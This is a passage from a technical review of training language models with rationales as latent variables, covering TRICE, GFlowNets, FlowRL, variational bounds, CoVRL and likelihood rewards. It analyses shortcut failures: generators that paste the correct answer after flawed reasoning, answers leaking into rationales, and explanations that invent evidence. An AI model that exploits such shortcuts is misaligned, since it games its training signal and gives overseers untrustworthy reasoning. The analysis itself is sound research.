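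Phan and colleagues give a real example from the same task. The question describes a fruit stand where loquats are the cheapest fruit and plums cost less than apples. The trained model wrote that apples cost less than loquats, which contradicts the question, but it still chose the correct option.

### Results with PaLM 2-M

Phan and colleagues tested TRICE with prompt tuning, which trains a sequence of vectors placed before each question and leaves the model's weights unchanged. They initialised these vectors from a few worked examples. In the "bootstrapped" runs, the model wrote the rationales in these examples, and Phan and colleagues kept ones that led to the right answer.

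The BIG-Bench Hard experiments used an instruction-tuned PaLM 2-M, trained separately on each task and usually tested on 100 questions. The GSM8K experiments used the base model because the instruction-tuning data already contained GSM8K. The rejection-sampling baseline draws four rationales per question and trains on the correct ones, with a quarter as many questions per step to keep compute equal. "Direct tuning" trains the model to answer without a rationale.

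The table gives the percentage of test questions answered correctly with greedy decoding, and the percentage of training questions with a valid rationale, meaning one that led to the correct answer.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard accuracy | Valid rationales | GSM8K accuracy | Valid rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRICE, bootstrapped | 72.8 | 98.8 | 74.7 | 98.8 |
| TRICE, bootstrapped, no control variate | 67.8 | 98.7 | 72.8 | 98.9 |
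| TRICE, human-written examples | 76.7 | 98.6 | 77.7 | 98.4 |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6 | – | 77.9 | – |
| STaR | 62.0 | 91.6 | 53.5 | 80.2 |
| Direct tuning | 70.4 | – | 19.4 | – |
| Tuning on human-written rationales | – | – | 58.6 | – |

On GSM8K, rejection sampling beat bootstrapped TRICE by 3.2 points, although Phan and colleagues conclude that TRICE outperforms rejection sampling. With 1,319 test questions, that gap is just under two standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Rejection sampling also scored higher, 87.0% against 82.3%, when the model answered by majority vote over 40 samples. TRICE's advantage on GSM8K was that it reached high accuracy on the training questions much faster.

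Rejection sampling was probably competitive because PaLM 2-M already solved many GSM8K problems. If the model answers a question correctly 50% of the time, four draws include at least one correct answer 94% of the time, so a stored rationale adds little. If its success rate is 1%, four draws include a correct answer only 4% of the time.

Results on BIG-Bench Hard differ greatly between tasks, which the averages obscure. Web of Lies, a task about who is telling the truth, accounts for more than a third of the benefit from the control variate. TRICE scored 99% on it with the control variate and 51% without. The initial examples mattered even more on some tasks. On multi-step arithmetic, TRICE scored 2% when bootstrapped and 59% with human-written examples, while direct tuning scored 49%. Accepting correct proposals doesn't give a model valid arithmetic if it produces almost none to begin with.

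The shares of valid rationales partly reflect how many attempts each method makes. On GSM8K, TRICE made about 86 random attempts per question. STaR ran for ten rounds. In each round it made one greedy attempt, plus one hinted attempt if the first failed, for a total of at most 20 attempts per question.

### Training a sampler with GFlowNets

In TRICE, attempts on one question help with another only through updates to the model. Hu and colleagues wanted a sampler that would learn from many questions how to sample from the posterior, then generate each sample in a single left-to-right pass. They trained it with the objective of generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which produce objects with probability proportional to a given reward.

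Here the reward is the joint probability of the rationale and the answer:

$$R(z) = p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

The language model can compute R(z) in one pass, and the posterior is R(z) divided by the unknown constant p(y | x). A sampler q that generates each rationale z with probability proportional to R(z) therefore samples from the posterior.

The objective avoids the unknown constant by comparing rationales with each other. Take a rationale of j tokens and a shorter one that stops after the first i of them. The sampler writes the same first i tokens in both cases. It then either stops or writes the remaining tokens and stops. If q is proportional to R, the relative probability of these two outcomes must equal the ratio of their rewards:

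$$\frac{q(z_{i+1:j} \mid z_{1:i})\;q(\text{stop} \mid z_{1:j})}{q(\text{stop} \mid z_{1:i})} = \frac{R(z_{1:j})}{R(z_{1:i})}$$

The loss is the squared difference between the logarithms of the two sides, summed over every pair i < j in a rationale. If the loss is zero for all possible rationales, q is exactly the posterior. The equation must hold for any text, however it was generated, so training can also use rationales from a buffer of earlier successes or from a more random version of the sampler.

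The sampler can serve as the E-step of EM. The M-step then fine-tunes the original language model on the sampled rationales together with the known answers. To fill gaps in stories, Hu and colleagues gave the sampler the text on both sides of the gap. GPT-4 rated the completed stories 3.4 out of 5 for coherence, compared with 2.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 4.3 for the human originals. For reasoning tasks, the sampler gets only the question, so it can also generate rationales for questions whose answers are unknown.

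### Proportional sampling and reward maximisation

A method that maximises expected reward has no reason to write anything except the highest-scoring rationale. Proportional sampling adds a preference for variety. Making q as close as possible to the posterior, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from q to the posterior, is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log R(z)\big] + H(q)$$

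where H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability. Without H(q), the best strategy would put all the probability on the single highest-scoring rationale.

In the pear example, a maximiser would always write the sound rationale, while a proportional sampler would write it 49% of the time and the irrelevant one 38% of the time. Variety helps when the highest-scoring rationale is bad, or when voting can combine several good arguments, but it also preserves mediocre rationales.

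Hu and colleagues demonstrated the difference by training GPT-J to generate random integers between 0 and 100, using either GFlowNet training or PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used policy-gradient method. PPO taught the model to write valid numbers but left their distribution heavily skewed, because the reward was the same whichever valid number the model wrote. GFlowNet training reduced the KL divergence from the uniform distribution from 3.37 to about 0.0001.

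### Reasoning experiments with GPT-J

Hu and colleagues then tested an instruction-tuned GPT-J on two reasoning tasks. In the first, the model labelled sentences about films as objective or subjective after training on only 10, 20 or 50 labelled examples. Its rationales were phrases of at most five tokens, such as "about a factual event", and the final answer was a majority vote over ten rationales.

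The second task was addition and subtraction with a calculator that handled only two numbers at a time, so the model had to plan the order of the steps. Training problems had three or four numbers, and the test included problems with five. The table shows test accuracy in percent.

| Method | Subjectivity, 10 labels | 20 labels | 50 labels | Arithmetic, 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
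| Few-shot prompting | 61.3 | 61.8 | 65.8 | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 64.3 | 69.1 | 89.7 | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| PPO | – | – | – | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| GFlowNet fine-tuning | 71.4 | 81.1 | 87.7 | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |
| GFlowNet, then one M-step | 75.2 | 78.7 | 89.9 | – | – | – |

GFlowNet fine-tuning helped most when labels were scarce, and with 50 labels it no longer outperformed supervised fine-tuning. The M-step improved accuracy with 10 and 50 labels but reduced it with 20.

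The arithmetic result depends on 50 problems with worked solutions, which Hu and colleagues supplied in addition to 1,000 question-answer pairs and used to fill the buffer at the start. Without these solutions, GFlowNet accuracy fell to 22.6%, 5.8% and 3.4% on problems with three, four and five numbers. The last two figures are about the same as those for GPT-J prompted without examples. The sampler could imitate and extend good rationales, but it rarely found them without the worked solutions.

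These starting solutions also complicate the explanation for PPO's failure. For 8 + 7 + 2 + 7, PPO's model repeated the expression, which had a log reward of −2.39, compared with −11.72 for the correct working. Hu and colleagues argue that GFlowNet training is robust to such errors in the reward because it matches the whole distribution. But a sampler that matched these rewards exactly would repeat the expression about 11,000 times as often as it wrote the correct working. GFlowNet's good results probably depended on the worked solutions, which led training towards valid calculations before the sampler fully matched the reward.

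On the subjectivity task, good starting rationales contributed more than variety in the final vote. GPT-J itself had written these rationales, which filled the buffer. Removing them lowered the score by 7 to 12 points. In runs without them, replacing the vote with a single rationale lowered it by a further 1 to 3 points.

### Posterior sampling in larger models

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, applied a related objective to models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Let π be the model in training, π_ref the original model, r the reward for an attempt z (rationale and answer together), and Z a learned estimate of the normalising constant. The basic loss is

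$$\big(\log Z(x) + \log \pi(z \mid x) - \beta\,r(x,z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z \mid x)\big)^2$$

Here β sets how strongly the reward counts and is unrelated to the β in TRICE. If the loss is zero everywhere, π is proportional to π_ref times exp(βr). When the reward is 0 or 1, π approaches the original model's posterior as β grows, because failed attempts lose almost all their weight.

The loss became unstable on outputs of up to 8,000 tokens, so FlowRL divides the log-probabilities by the output's length. It also standardises the rewards within each group of attempts, as GRPO does. Dividing by length makes the optimum depend on each output's length, and the optimum no longer equals the posterior even for large β.

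FlowRL averaged 48.4% over six mathematics benchmarks with the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 43.3% for PPO and 38.3% for GRPO. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it averaged 35.6%, compared with 32.0% for PPO and 32.5% for GRPO. However, the smaller model did worse with FlowRL than with GRPO on the AMC 2023 competition problems (54.5% compared with 64.5%). The larger model's score on the Minerva benchmark fell from 27.0% to 19.0% after GRPO training, which suggests that GRPO was a weak baseline in this setting.

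GPT-4o-mini, acting as judge, gave FlowRL's solutions to competition problems nearly twice the diversity score of PPO's. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, FlowRL led PPO by 2.3 points in average accuracy but by only 1.8 points in the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, even though more varied solutions should help most when a model can try a problem several times.

*GFlowRL* (2026) still aims to match a reweighted version of the original model, but estimates the normalising constant from the current group of attempts. For raw text, Ruan and colleagues use repeated sampling to improve the model's own approximation to the posterior before each round of training. They do this because it is unclear whether a model can improve by training on its own unselected thoughts.

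Masked diffusion models make it much easier to condition on the answer, because they learn to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. In *Rethinking Reasoning with Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Horvitz, Singhal and colleagues (2025) insert the question and the correct answer, leave the space between them masked, and let the model fill in the rationale. They describe the results as posterior samples. The samples are exact only if the model's predictions for every pattern of gaps are consistent with a single joint distribution, which training encourages but does not guarantee.

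Horvitz and colleagues tried this with LLaDA-8B on the 1,419 GSM8K training problems that its instruction-tuned version had failed to solve. Two automated judges rated 38% and 43% of the instruction-tuned model's new rationales as correct. Both figures were higher than those for rationales the same model wrote with a STaR-style hint in the prompt.

They then had the base model write rationales for all 7,473 training problems and fine-tuned it on them. Test accuracy rose from 51.2% to 66.1%, slightly above the 64.6% from fine-tuning on human-written solutions. The training set had one rationale for every problem, including the flawed ones. On the 1,419 hard problems, the judges had rated only 31% and 36% of the base model's rationales as correct.

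## Generators that see the answer, and variational bounds

An answer-conditioned generator, q(z | x, y), writes rationales with the correct answer in its prompt. STaR's rationalisation uses one, then trains the model on those rationales as if it had written them from the question alone. Variational inference accounts for the difference by replacing the intractable log marginal likelihood with a lower bound that falls when the generator writes text the model would not have written without the answer.

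### The evidence lower bound

Take any distribution q over rationales. Multiplying and dividing each term of the marginal likelihood by q(z) turns the sum into an average over q:

$$\log p(y \mid x) = \log \sum_z q(z)\,\frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z)}$$

The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

$$\log p(y \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z \mid x)\big)$$

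The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound (ELBO). It equals the sum of expected log reward and entropy from the discussion of GFlowNets. The gap between the two sides is the KL divergence from q to the posterior, so the bound is exact when q is the posterior.

The first term is high when q writes rationales after which the model gives the correct answer. Because the term averages logarithms, occasional failures lower it sharply. An answer likelihood of 0.1 contributes −2.3, and one of 0.001 contributes −6.9. If the likelihood can only be 0 or 1, the whole bound is minus infinity whenever q has any chance of writing a rationale that fails.

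The second term is a penalty summed over the tokens of the rationale. It compares each token's probability under q with its probability under the model that sees only the question. Text that the model would have written anyway adds nothing to the penalty. If the generator always opens with "Since the answer is no", and the model would open that way once in a million attempts, those words add about 13.8 nats (a nat is the unit of information based on natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

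The earlier pear example shows how the terms trade off. The model writes the sound, irrelevant and wrong rationales with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, and the log marginal likelihood is log 0.39, or −0.94.

| Generator | Expected log answer likelihood | KL from the prior | ELBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the prior | −1.37 | 0 | −1.37 |
| Same as the posterior | −0.59 | 0.35 | −0.94 |
| Always the sound rationale | −0.05 | 1.61 | −1.66 |

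The generator that always produces the sound rationale has the lowest bound of the three, because the model itself produces that rationale only a fifth of the time. The penalty measures how far the generator's distribution over rationales is from the model's current one, regardless of which rationales are sound. It shrinks as the model learns to produce the sound rationale. If the model did so every time, the penalty would be zero and the bound would rise to −0.05.

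### The mismatch at test time

Training with the bound resembles EM. One step improves q. The other holds q fixed and updates the model with the gradient derived earlier, averaged over q instead of the posterior. The model therefore learns to produce rationales like the generator's when given only the question.

A generator that doesn't see the answer is simpler. It can be the model itself, which makes the penalty zero, and several reinforcement-learning methods do this. But on a hard question, most of its rationales don't lead to the correct answer, and the bound is loose. The posterior over rationales depends on the answer y, so in general only a generator that receives y can match it.

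Showing q the answer has a disadvantage at test time, when the model must write the rationale itself without knowing the answer. The model may have learned to imitate steps that make sense only to a writer who already knows the answer. It was also trained to answer after reading q's rationales, which may differ from its own.

### An early version with explanations of labels

In *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020) applied the bound to text classification with a method called ELV. The two tasks were naming the relation between two marked entities in a sentence and deciding whether a review is positive or negative about a particular term. The latent variable is a short explanation, such as "The word 'best' directly precedes the term."

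ELV starts with 70 to 203 human explanations per dataset, in addition to labels. The generator, a pretrained model called UniLM, generates an explanation from a sentence and its label. A classifier built on BERT, another pretrained model, predicts the label from a sentence and explanations. The E-step moves the generator towards the posterior that the classifier implies, and the M-step trains the classifier on the generator's explanations.

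For the prior, ELV retrieves ten explanations that belong to similar sentences. Zhou, Hu and colleagues chose this over a text generator because they found that explanations generated without a label were often irrelevant or misleading. The classifier also trains on retrieved explanations, so its training data includes the kind of input it will get at test time.

The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for four datasets. The middle row gives the scores for a classifier trained using explanations but without the E-step.

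| Method | TACRED | SemEval | Restaurant | Laptop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base without explanations | 64.7 | 78.3 | 75.4 | 72.4 |
| ELV, M-step only | 65.4 | 80.2 | 76.2 | 74.1 |
| ELV | 65.9 | 80.7 | 77.8 | 75.2 |

Explanations accounted for most of the gain on the first two datasets, where variational training of the generator added only half a point, but it added more on the two review datasets. Gains were much larger when labels were scarce. With 107 labelled restaurant reviews and the rest unlabelled, a self-training version of ELV reached 59.5, compared with 47.2 for ordinary self-training.

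The content of the explanations did affect the classifier. Replacing 80% of their words at random lowered the score to 73.2 on Restaurant and 70.9 on Laptop, both below the scores of BERT without explanations.

Five graduate students rated explanations for 100 restaurant reviews on a scale from 1 to 5. ELV scored 4.20 for correctness (whether the stated reason would support the label) and 3.51 for consistency (whether the explanation is true of the sentence). A UniLM generator fine-tuned only on the human explanations scored 3.94 and 3.14. ELV's consistency score may be lower because a generator that knows the label can make up evidence for it. For example, one reviewer wrote that service was awful because staff were overwhelmed on a Saturday night. ELV's explanation for the negative label was that the word "unbearable" occurs within three words after "staff", which would support the label,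 but "unbearable" is not in the review.

ELV's explanations also cannot have caused the predictions they accompany, because the generator writes them afterwards. At test time, the classifier predicts a label from the retrieved explanations, and the generator then writes an explanation for that label. Zhou, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the generator can produce whatever seems to fit the predicted label. They argue that using generated explanations to help train the classifier partly mitigates this problem.

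### Why importance weights shortened the rationales

When they developed TRICE, Phan and colleagues considered variational EM but noted that it is difficult with discrete latent variables such as text. They tried reweighted wake-sleep instead. This method draws M rationales for a question from an answer-conditioned generator, which they call a guide, and gives each a weight proportional to

$$w(z) = \frac{p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)}{q(z \mid x, y)}$$

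It scales the weights to add up to one, then trains both the model and the guide to make the heavily weighted rationales more probable. The weights correct for sampling from the guide instead of the posterior. STaR leaves out this correction when it trains on rationalised text.

In some runs the rationales became shorter and shorter until they were empty. Phan and colleagues offer a partial explanation. With an answer likelihood of 0 or 1, the weight of a correct rationale is a product of ratios, one per token:

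$$w(z) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})}{q(z_t \mid x, y, z_{<t})}$$

Each ratio averages exactly 1 over tokens sampled from the guide. But these tokens tend to be more probable under the guide than under the model, so most ratios are below 1 and a few are far above it.

An invented example shows how quickly this compounds. Suppose the ratio is 0.9 at 99% of tokens and 10.9 at the rare other 1%, so that it averages 1. A correct rationale of 10 tokens usually contains no rare token and has a weight of 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The most common weight for a rationale of 50 tokens is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.005. If a question has only these two rationales, the short one gets more than 98% of the total weight. The long one gets more weight than the short one only if it has at least two rare tokens, which happens about 9% of the time.

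Rare large weights would restore the balance over infinitely many samples, but they are usually missing from a handful, so training favours short text unless it is much less likely to be correct. The guide then generates shorter rationales, the next round of weights favours the shortest of those, and the cycle repeats. This preference for brevity comes from estimating the weights with too few samples and is absent from the exact objective.

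### Pasted answers

Careful initialisation and learning-rate tuning sometimes prevented the collapse, but Phan and colleagues then found that the guide produced nearly the same rationale as the model would have from the question alone. It then appended the correct answer, whether or not that answer followed from the rationale.

In their example, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which increase the value of the house by 150%. The question asks for his profit. The increase is $120,000, so the house is worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. The guide's rationale used the increase as the new value, subtracted the total cost of $130,000 from $120,000, and got −$10,000. Yet its final answer was 70,000. The model made the same mistake in nearly the same words, but its final answer was −10,000.

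Phan and colleagues measured the pattern in one run by splitting the KL divergence between guide and model at the point where the final answer begins. The divergence averaged about 0.61 nats for all the text before that point, so seeing the answer had hardly changed the reasoning. For the answer itself it averaged 42.5 nats, which means the guide gave its text a probability roughly 3 × 10¹⁸ times as high as the model did, as a geometric average.

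We can use the bound to judge how far the pasting guide is from the posterior. When the answer likelihood is 0 or 1, the posterior's KL penalty is −log p(y | x), which is 4.6 nats for a question the model solves 1% of the time and 6.9 nats for one it solves 0.1% of the time. A penalty of 43 nats would be appropriate only for a question the model solves about once in five quintillion attempts. The pasting guide was therefore a very poor approximation to the posterior, and calculating the ELBO exactly would have shown this.

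Scaling the weights probably helped to hide the problem. If the samples for a question include both an answer reached by reasoning and a pasted one, the reasoned sample gets nearly all the weight. But if the only correct samples have pasted answers, scaling can raise their tiny weights until they carry the full weight for that question. This would happen most often on hard questions, where samples rarely reach the answer by reasoning. The model can't learn to paste in the same way, since it doesn't see the answer, but it could still learn from these samples that an answer need not follow from the working before it.

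Zelikman and colleagues had seen a similar fault, hint short-cutting, in STaR's rationalisations. One rationale supports "airport" but then concludes with "train station", the hinted answer. The example passes STaR's filter because its conclusion is correct.

### Variational training on long traces

By 2025, several groups were training generators that see the answer for models that reason over thousands of tokens. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, by Zhou, Liu and colleagues, uses a separate generator q with the correct answer in its prompt as a hint. The method tightens the ELBO by averaging over K rationales before taking the logarithm:

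$$\mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_K \sim q}\left[\log \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{p(z_k \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z_k)}{q(z_k \mid x, y)}\right]$$

With K = 1 this bound is the ELBO, and it approaches the log marginal likelihood as K grows. In the pear example, a generator equal to the prior gives a bound of −1.37 with one sample and −1.17 with two, while the true log marginal likelihood is −0.94. The gradient for the model again uses scaled importance weights, so the method could have had the same problem with short text.

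Zhou, Liu and colleagues changed the weights because products over thousands of tokens were too variable. They replace the ratio for a whole rationale with its geometric mean per token:

$$\left(\frac{p(z \mid x)}{q(z \mid x, y)}\right)^{1/|z|}$$

where |z| is the number of tokens. This biases the estimate, but it also removes most of the advantage of short text. In the invented example above, the typical rationales of 10 and 50 tokens would both have a ratio of 0.9.

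The other factor in the weight is the answer likelihood. A correct answer can take many forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5, so the method samples several answers after each rationale and uses the share that a checker accepts, rather than the probability of a reference answer. Zhou, Liu and colleagues prove that sampling has the lower worst-case variance if the accuracy after the rationale is at least one divided by the number of acceptable forms. With ten forms and 50% accuracy, the worst-case variance is 0.25 for sampling and 2.25 for the reference-answer method.

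They also changed how the generator learns. Maximising the ELBO over q minimises KL(q ‖ posterior), which is an average over the generator's own text. This behaved unexpectedly in pilot experiments, and they warn that the generator may take shortcuts such as leaking the answer into the rationale. They minimise KL(posterior ‖ q) instead. Their algorithm samples rationales from the model, which is given only the question, and fine-tunes the generator to reproduce the successful ones with the answer in its prompt. The generator therefore imitates only text produced without access to the answer, so it has no pasted answers to copy. However, it learns nothing from a question on which every sampled rationale fails.

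The experiments started from rationales as well as answers. The training set contains 16,710 mathematics and programming problems, each with a long rationale written by DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ-32B-Preview, two stronger reasoning models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues first fine-tuned a model on these rationales, then trained the generator, which wrote eight rationales per problem. They trained the final model on the highest-weighted of the eight together with the original rationale. They ran this procedure once instead of alternating between generator and model.

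The table gives average accuracy in percent on five mathematics benchmarks. Distillation means fine-tuning only on the original rationales.

| Starting model | Before training | Distillation | Variational reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 21.4 | 51.4 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 33.3 | 58.5 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.5 | 70.3 | 72.0 |

Most of the improvement over the starting models comes from distillation. The variational step adds about four points for the two smaller models and less than two for the largest. It also helps outside mathematics, raising the 4-billion-parameter model from 40.4% after distillation to 46.1% on benchmarks in programming, science and general knowledge.

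These gains depended on the generator seeing the answer. When the 4-billion-parameter model's extra rationales came from a model that had not seen the answer, its mathematics average fell from 55.7% to 48.2%, below distillation alone. The answer-conditioned rationales therefore contained something beyond extra text per problem that helped the final model on new questions, where it could not see the answer.

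### One model with two prompts

*Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* uses a single model as both prior and generator, with a different prompt for each role. The prior is prompted to reason and then answer, while the generator is given the answer first and prompted for the reasoning. The method, CoVRL, needs no program to check answers, because its reward is the log-probability of the reference answer given the rationale.

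CoVRL addresses the mismatch at test time directly. The ELBO's penalty, KL(q ‖ prior), discourages the generator from writing text that the prior finds improbable, but it does not make the generator cover everything that the prior finds probable. If q always gave the sound argument about pears, training would never visit the remark about orchards, although the model writes it 30% of the time from the question alone. CoVRL therefore puts a mixture in place of q in the bound. At each token the mixture is

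$$p'(z_t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,p(z_t \mid x, z_{<t}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q(z_t \mid x, y, z_{<t})$$

Sampling from this mixture would require two predictions for every token. CoVRL instead draws each whole rationale from one of the two prompts, chosen at random, and corrects for the difference with importance ratios. The loss applies these ratios to each token separately rather than multiplying them over the rationale, so long rationales are not down-weighted as they were in wake-sleep. For a token sampled from the generator, the ratio before any update is ½ + ½(p/q), which is never below one half.

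In the main experiment, CoVRL trained Qwen2.5-7B on non-mathematical questions. The model's average accuracy on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science and general knowledge rose from 37.8% to 50.2%. Four earlier methods that sample rationales from the question alone scored between 44.7% and 47.9% after training on the same data. RAVR, which samples only with the answer visible, scored 47.8%. In this comparison, the method that always showed the generator the answer did no better than the best method that hid it, and the gain came from combining both kinds of sample. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, however, three of the five baselines scored higher than CoVRL's 30.4%.

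Varying the proportions supports the same conclusion. CoVRL did best when half the rationales came from each prompt. It did worse when 90% of the samples used the answer, and worse still when only 10% did. At 10%, the rationales also became shorter during training. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning* attributes this to the reward being hard to improve, which makes the KL penalty the easier term to reduce. A shorter rationale has fewer tokens on which the two distributions can differ, so shortening it can lower the penalty even without the weighting problem found in wake-sleep.

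The penalty was necessary. When its coefficient was cut to 0.1, the two distributions diverged and average accuracy fell to 27.4%, ten points below the untrained model. Evidently, a generator that is free to use the answer can train the model to reason in ways that reduce its accuracy when the answer is unavailable.

### Whether the newer methods avoid pasted answers

Both 2025 methods separate the rationale from the final answer, which prevents the failure that Phan and colleagues observed. Their guide wrote the final answer as part of z. In the newer objectives, the generator writes only the reasoning, and a model computes the answer likelihood from the question and that reasoning. If a rationale about Josh's house ended at −10,000, the model would probably answer −10,000 and the rationale would score low.

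A generator can still leak the answer inside the rationale. Suppose it adds, "But that cannot be right, so the profit must be 70,000." The model's likelihood of answering 70,000 will then be close to 1, and only the comparison with the prior penalizes the added sentence.

The geometric mean in *Variational Reasoning* makes that comparison much weaker. If a 2,000-token rationale had the 43 nats of divergence from the wake-sleep run, the uncorrected ratio would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, small enough to give the rationale almost no weight whenever there was an alternative without a leak. The geometric mean would be e^(−43/2000), or about 0.98. A rationale that leaked the answer and guaranteed success would then outweigh one without a leak that led to the right answer 90% of the time, if the latter's ratio were 1. The geometric mean protects long rationales but removes most of the protection against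 leaks, so the method depends on the generator's training to prevent them.

CoVRL keeps an explicit penalty, and the collapse at a coefficient of 0.1 shows that it has a strong effect. But the training curves do not settle whether answers leak. Rationales written with the answer visible consistently earned higher rewards than those written without it. CoVRL's paper takes this as a sign of better reasoning, but leaked answers would produce the same gap. A falling KL loss is also ambiguous, because the total does not show where in the text the remaining divergence is. In the wake-sleep run, almost 99% of it was in the final answer.

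The paper's claim of better "coherence" between rationale and answer is about how reliably the rationale predicts the reference answer's wording. A correct rationale can earn a low reward because it leads to an answer phrased differently from the reference, and seeing the reference helps the generator avoid this. The rationale's steps still need not be valid.

Higher accuracy on new questions is better evidence, though indirect. Training on rationales that contained only ordinary mistakes and pasted answers would be unlikely to improve a model that has to work without the answer. But a training set with many flawed rationales can still help, as it did when Horvitz and colleagues trained on diffusion-written rationales for every GSM8K problem. The accuracy results therefore make it unlikely that nearly all rationales from the 2025 methods contain pasted answers, but a substantial minority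 might. Splitting the KL divergence by position, as Phan and colleagues did, would estimate the number more directly.

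## Answer likelihood as a reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can use answer likelihood without an answer-conditioned generator. The model writes rationales from the question alone, and each rationale earns a reward that depends on how probable it makes the reference answer, meaning the answer stored in the dataset. A typical training step has five parts:

1. Sample a group of rationales for one question, stopping each where the answer would begin.
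2. Append the reference answer to each rationale.
3. Run the model once over each combined text to get the probability of every token in the reference answer.
4. Turn these probabilities into a reward, and subtract the average reward of the other rationales in the group.
5. Make rationales with a positive result more probable and those with a negative result less probable.

This procedure never checks whether an answer is correct, so it works on any question that comes with a reference answer. This includes questions whose answers are harder for a program to compare than numbers. For example, a program cannot easily tell whether two proofs establish the same theorem or whether two pieces of advice are equally good.

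Answer likelihood is also a more informative reward than a 0 or 1 for whether a sampled answer is correct. Suppose the model would answer correctly 2% of the time after one rationale and 10% of the time after another. If one answer is sampled after each, both will usually be wrong and get a 0. Answer likelihood gives the second rationale a higher reward without sampling any answers.

### Three objectives

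Training can maximise the expected answer probability, the expected log-probability, or the log of the expected probability. All three take an average over rationales drawn from the prior. The expected probability is the marginal likelihood p(y | x), and the third objective is its logarithm. Jensen's inequality puts the two logarithmic objectives in order:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\log p(y \mid x, z)\big] \;\le\; \log \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[p(y \mid x, z)\big]$$

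The two sides are equal only if every rationale the model might write gives the answer the same probability. The left side is the ELBO with the generator set equal to the prior. In the pear example, the left side is −1.37 and the right side is −0.94.

When the objective is expected log-probability, the gradient for each rationale is its prior probability multiplied by how far the answer's log-likelihood given that rationale is above or below the average. For the sound rationale, this is 0.2 × (−0.05 + 1.37), or about 0.26.

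| Rationale | Prior | Answer likelihood | Push under expected log-probability | Push under log of expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.2 | 0.95 | +0.26 | +0.29 |
| Irrelevant | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.08 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.47 | −0.37 |

Expected probability gives pushes 0.39 times as large as those in the last column.

The irrelevant remark about autumn gains much more under expected log-probability. On a log scale, the step from 0.1 to 0.5 is more than twice the step from 0.5 to 0.95, so the objective mostly separates the wrong rationale from the other two. The push on the irrelevant remark turns negative once the average has risen far enough, as it does under the marginal objective. If the answer likelihoods stay fixed, all three objectives have the same optimum, which is always to write the sound rationale.

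Expected probability and expected log-probability can also rank two models differently, because occasional failures sharply lower an average of logarithms. If one model's rationales always give the answer a likelihood of 0.5, and another's give it 0.99 nine times out of ten and 0.0001 otherwise, the second model has a higher expected probability (0.89 versus 0.5) but a lower expected log-probability (−0.93 versus −0.69).

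When answers are long, the model can learn only if the reward is the logarithm of the answer's probability rather than the probability itself. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B initially gave reference proofs an average log-probability of −1.29 per token. At that average, a 300-token proof has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶⁸. Training raised the average to −1.11, which would raise the proof's probability to about 10⁻¹⁴⁵. Its log-probability would rise by about 54 nats, but a reward equal to the probability would still be effectively zero.

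### Bounds from several samples

The multi-sample bound used in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* has a simpler form when the rationales come from the prior, because the prior cancels out of its weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_n = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,\dots,z_n}\left[\log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, z_i)\right]$$

With one rationale (n = 1), it is the expected log-probability of the answer. In the pear example, increasing n from two to four raises it from −1.17 to −1.05.

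Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, use this bound in a method called JEPO (Jensen's Evidence lower bound Policy Optimization). JEPO scores each rationale by how much it adds to the group's result:

$$A_i = \log \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} p(y \mid x, z_j) \;-\; \log \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \ne i} p(y \mid x, z_j)$$

Suppose a group of four samples contains the sound rationale once, the irrelevant one once and the wrong one twice. The table shows JEPO's scores alongside those from the one-sample bound, which compare each rationale's log-likelihood with the average of the other three.

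| Rationale | One-sample score | JEPO score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | +1.71 | +0.57 |
| Irrelevant | +0.86 | +0.07 |
| Wrong (each) | −1.29 | −0.23 |

The irrelevant rationale gets half as much credit as the sound one under the one-sample bound, but only about an eighth as much under JEPO. In practice, JEPO also rescales and clips the scores, so these ratios only approximate its updates.

Long answers make JEPO's scores much more lopsided. The likelihood of a long answer can differ by many orders of magnitude from one rationale to another, so the best rationale accounts for almost all of the group's mean. In a group of four, the best rationale gets a large positive score and each of the others gets about log(3/4), or −0.29, however good or bad it is.

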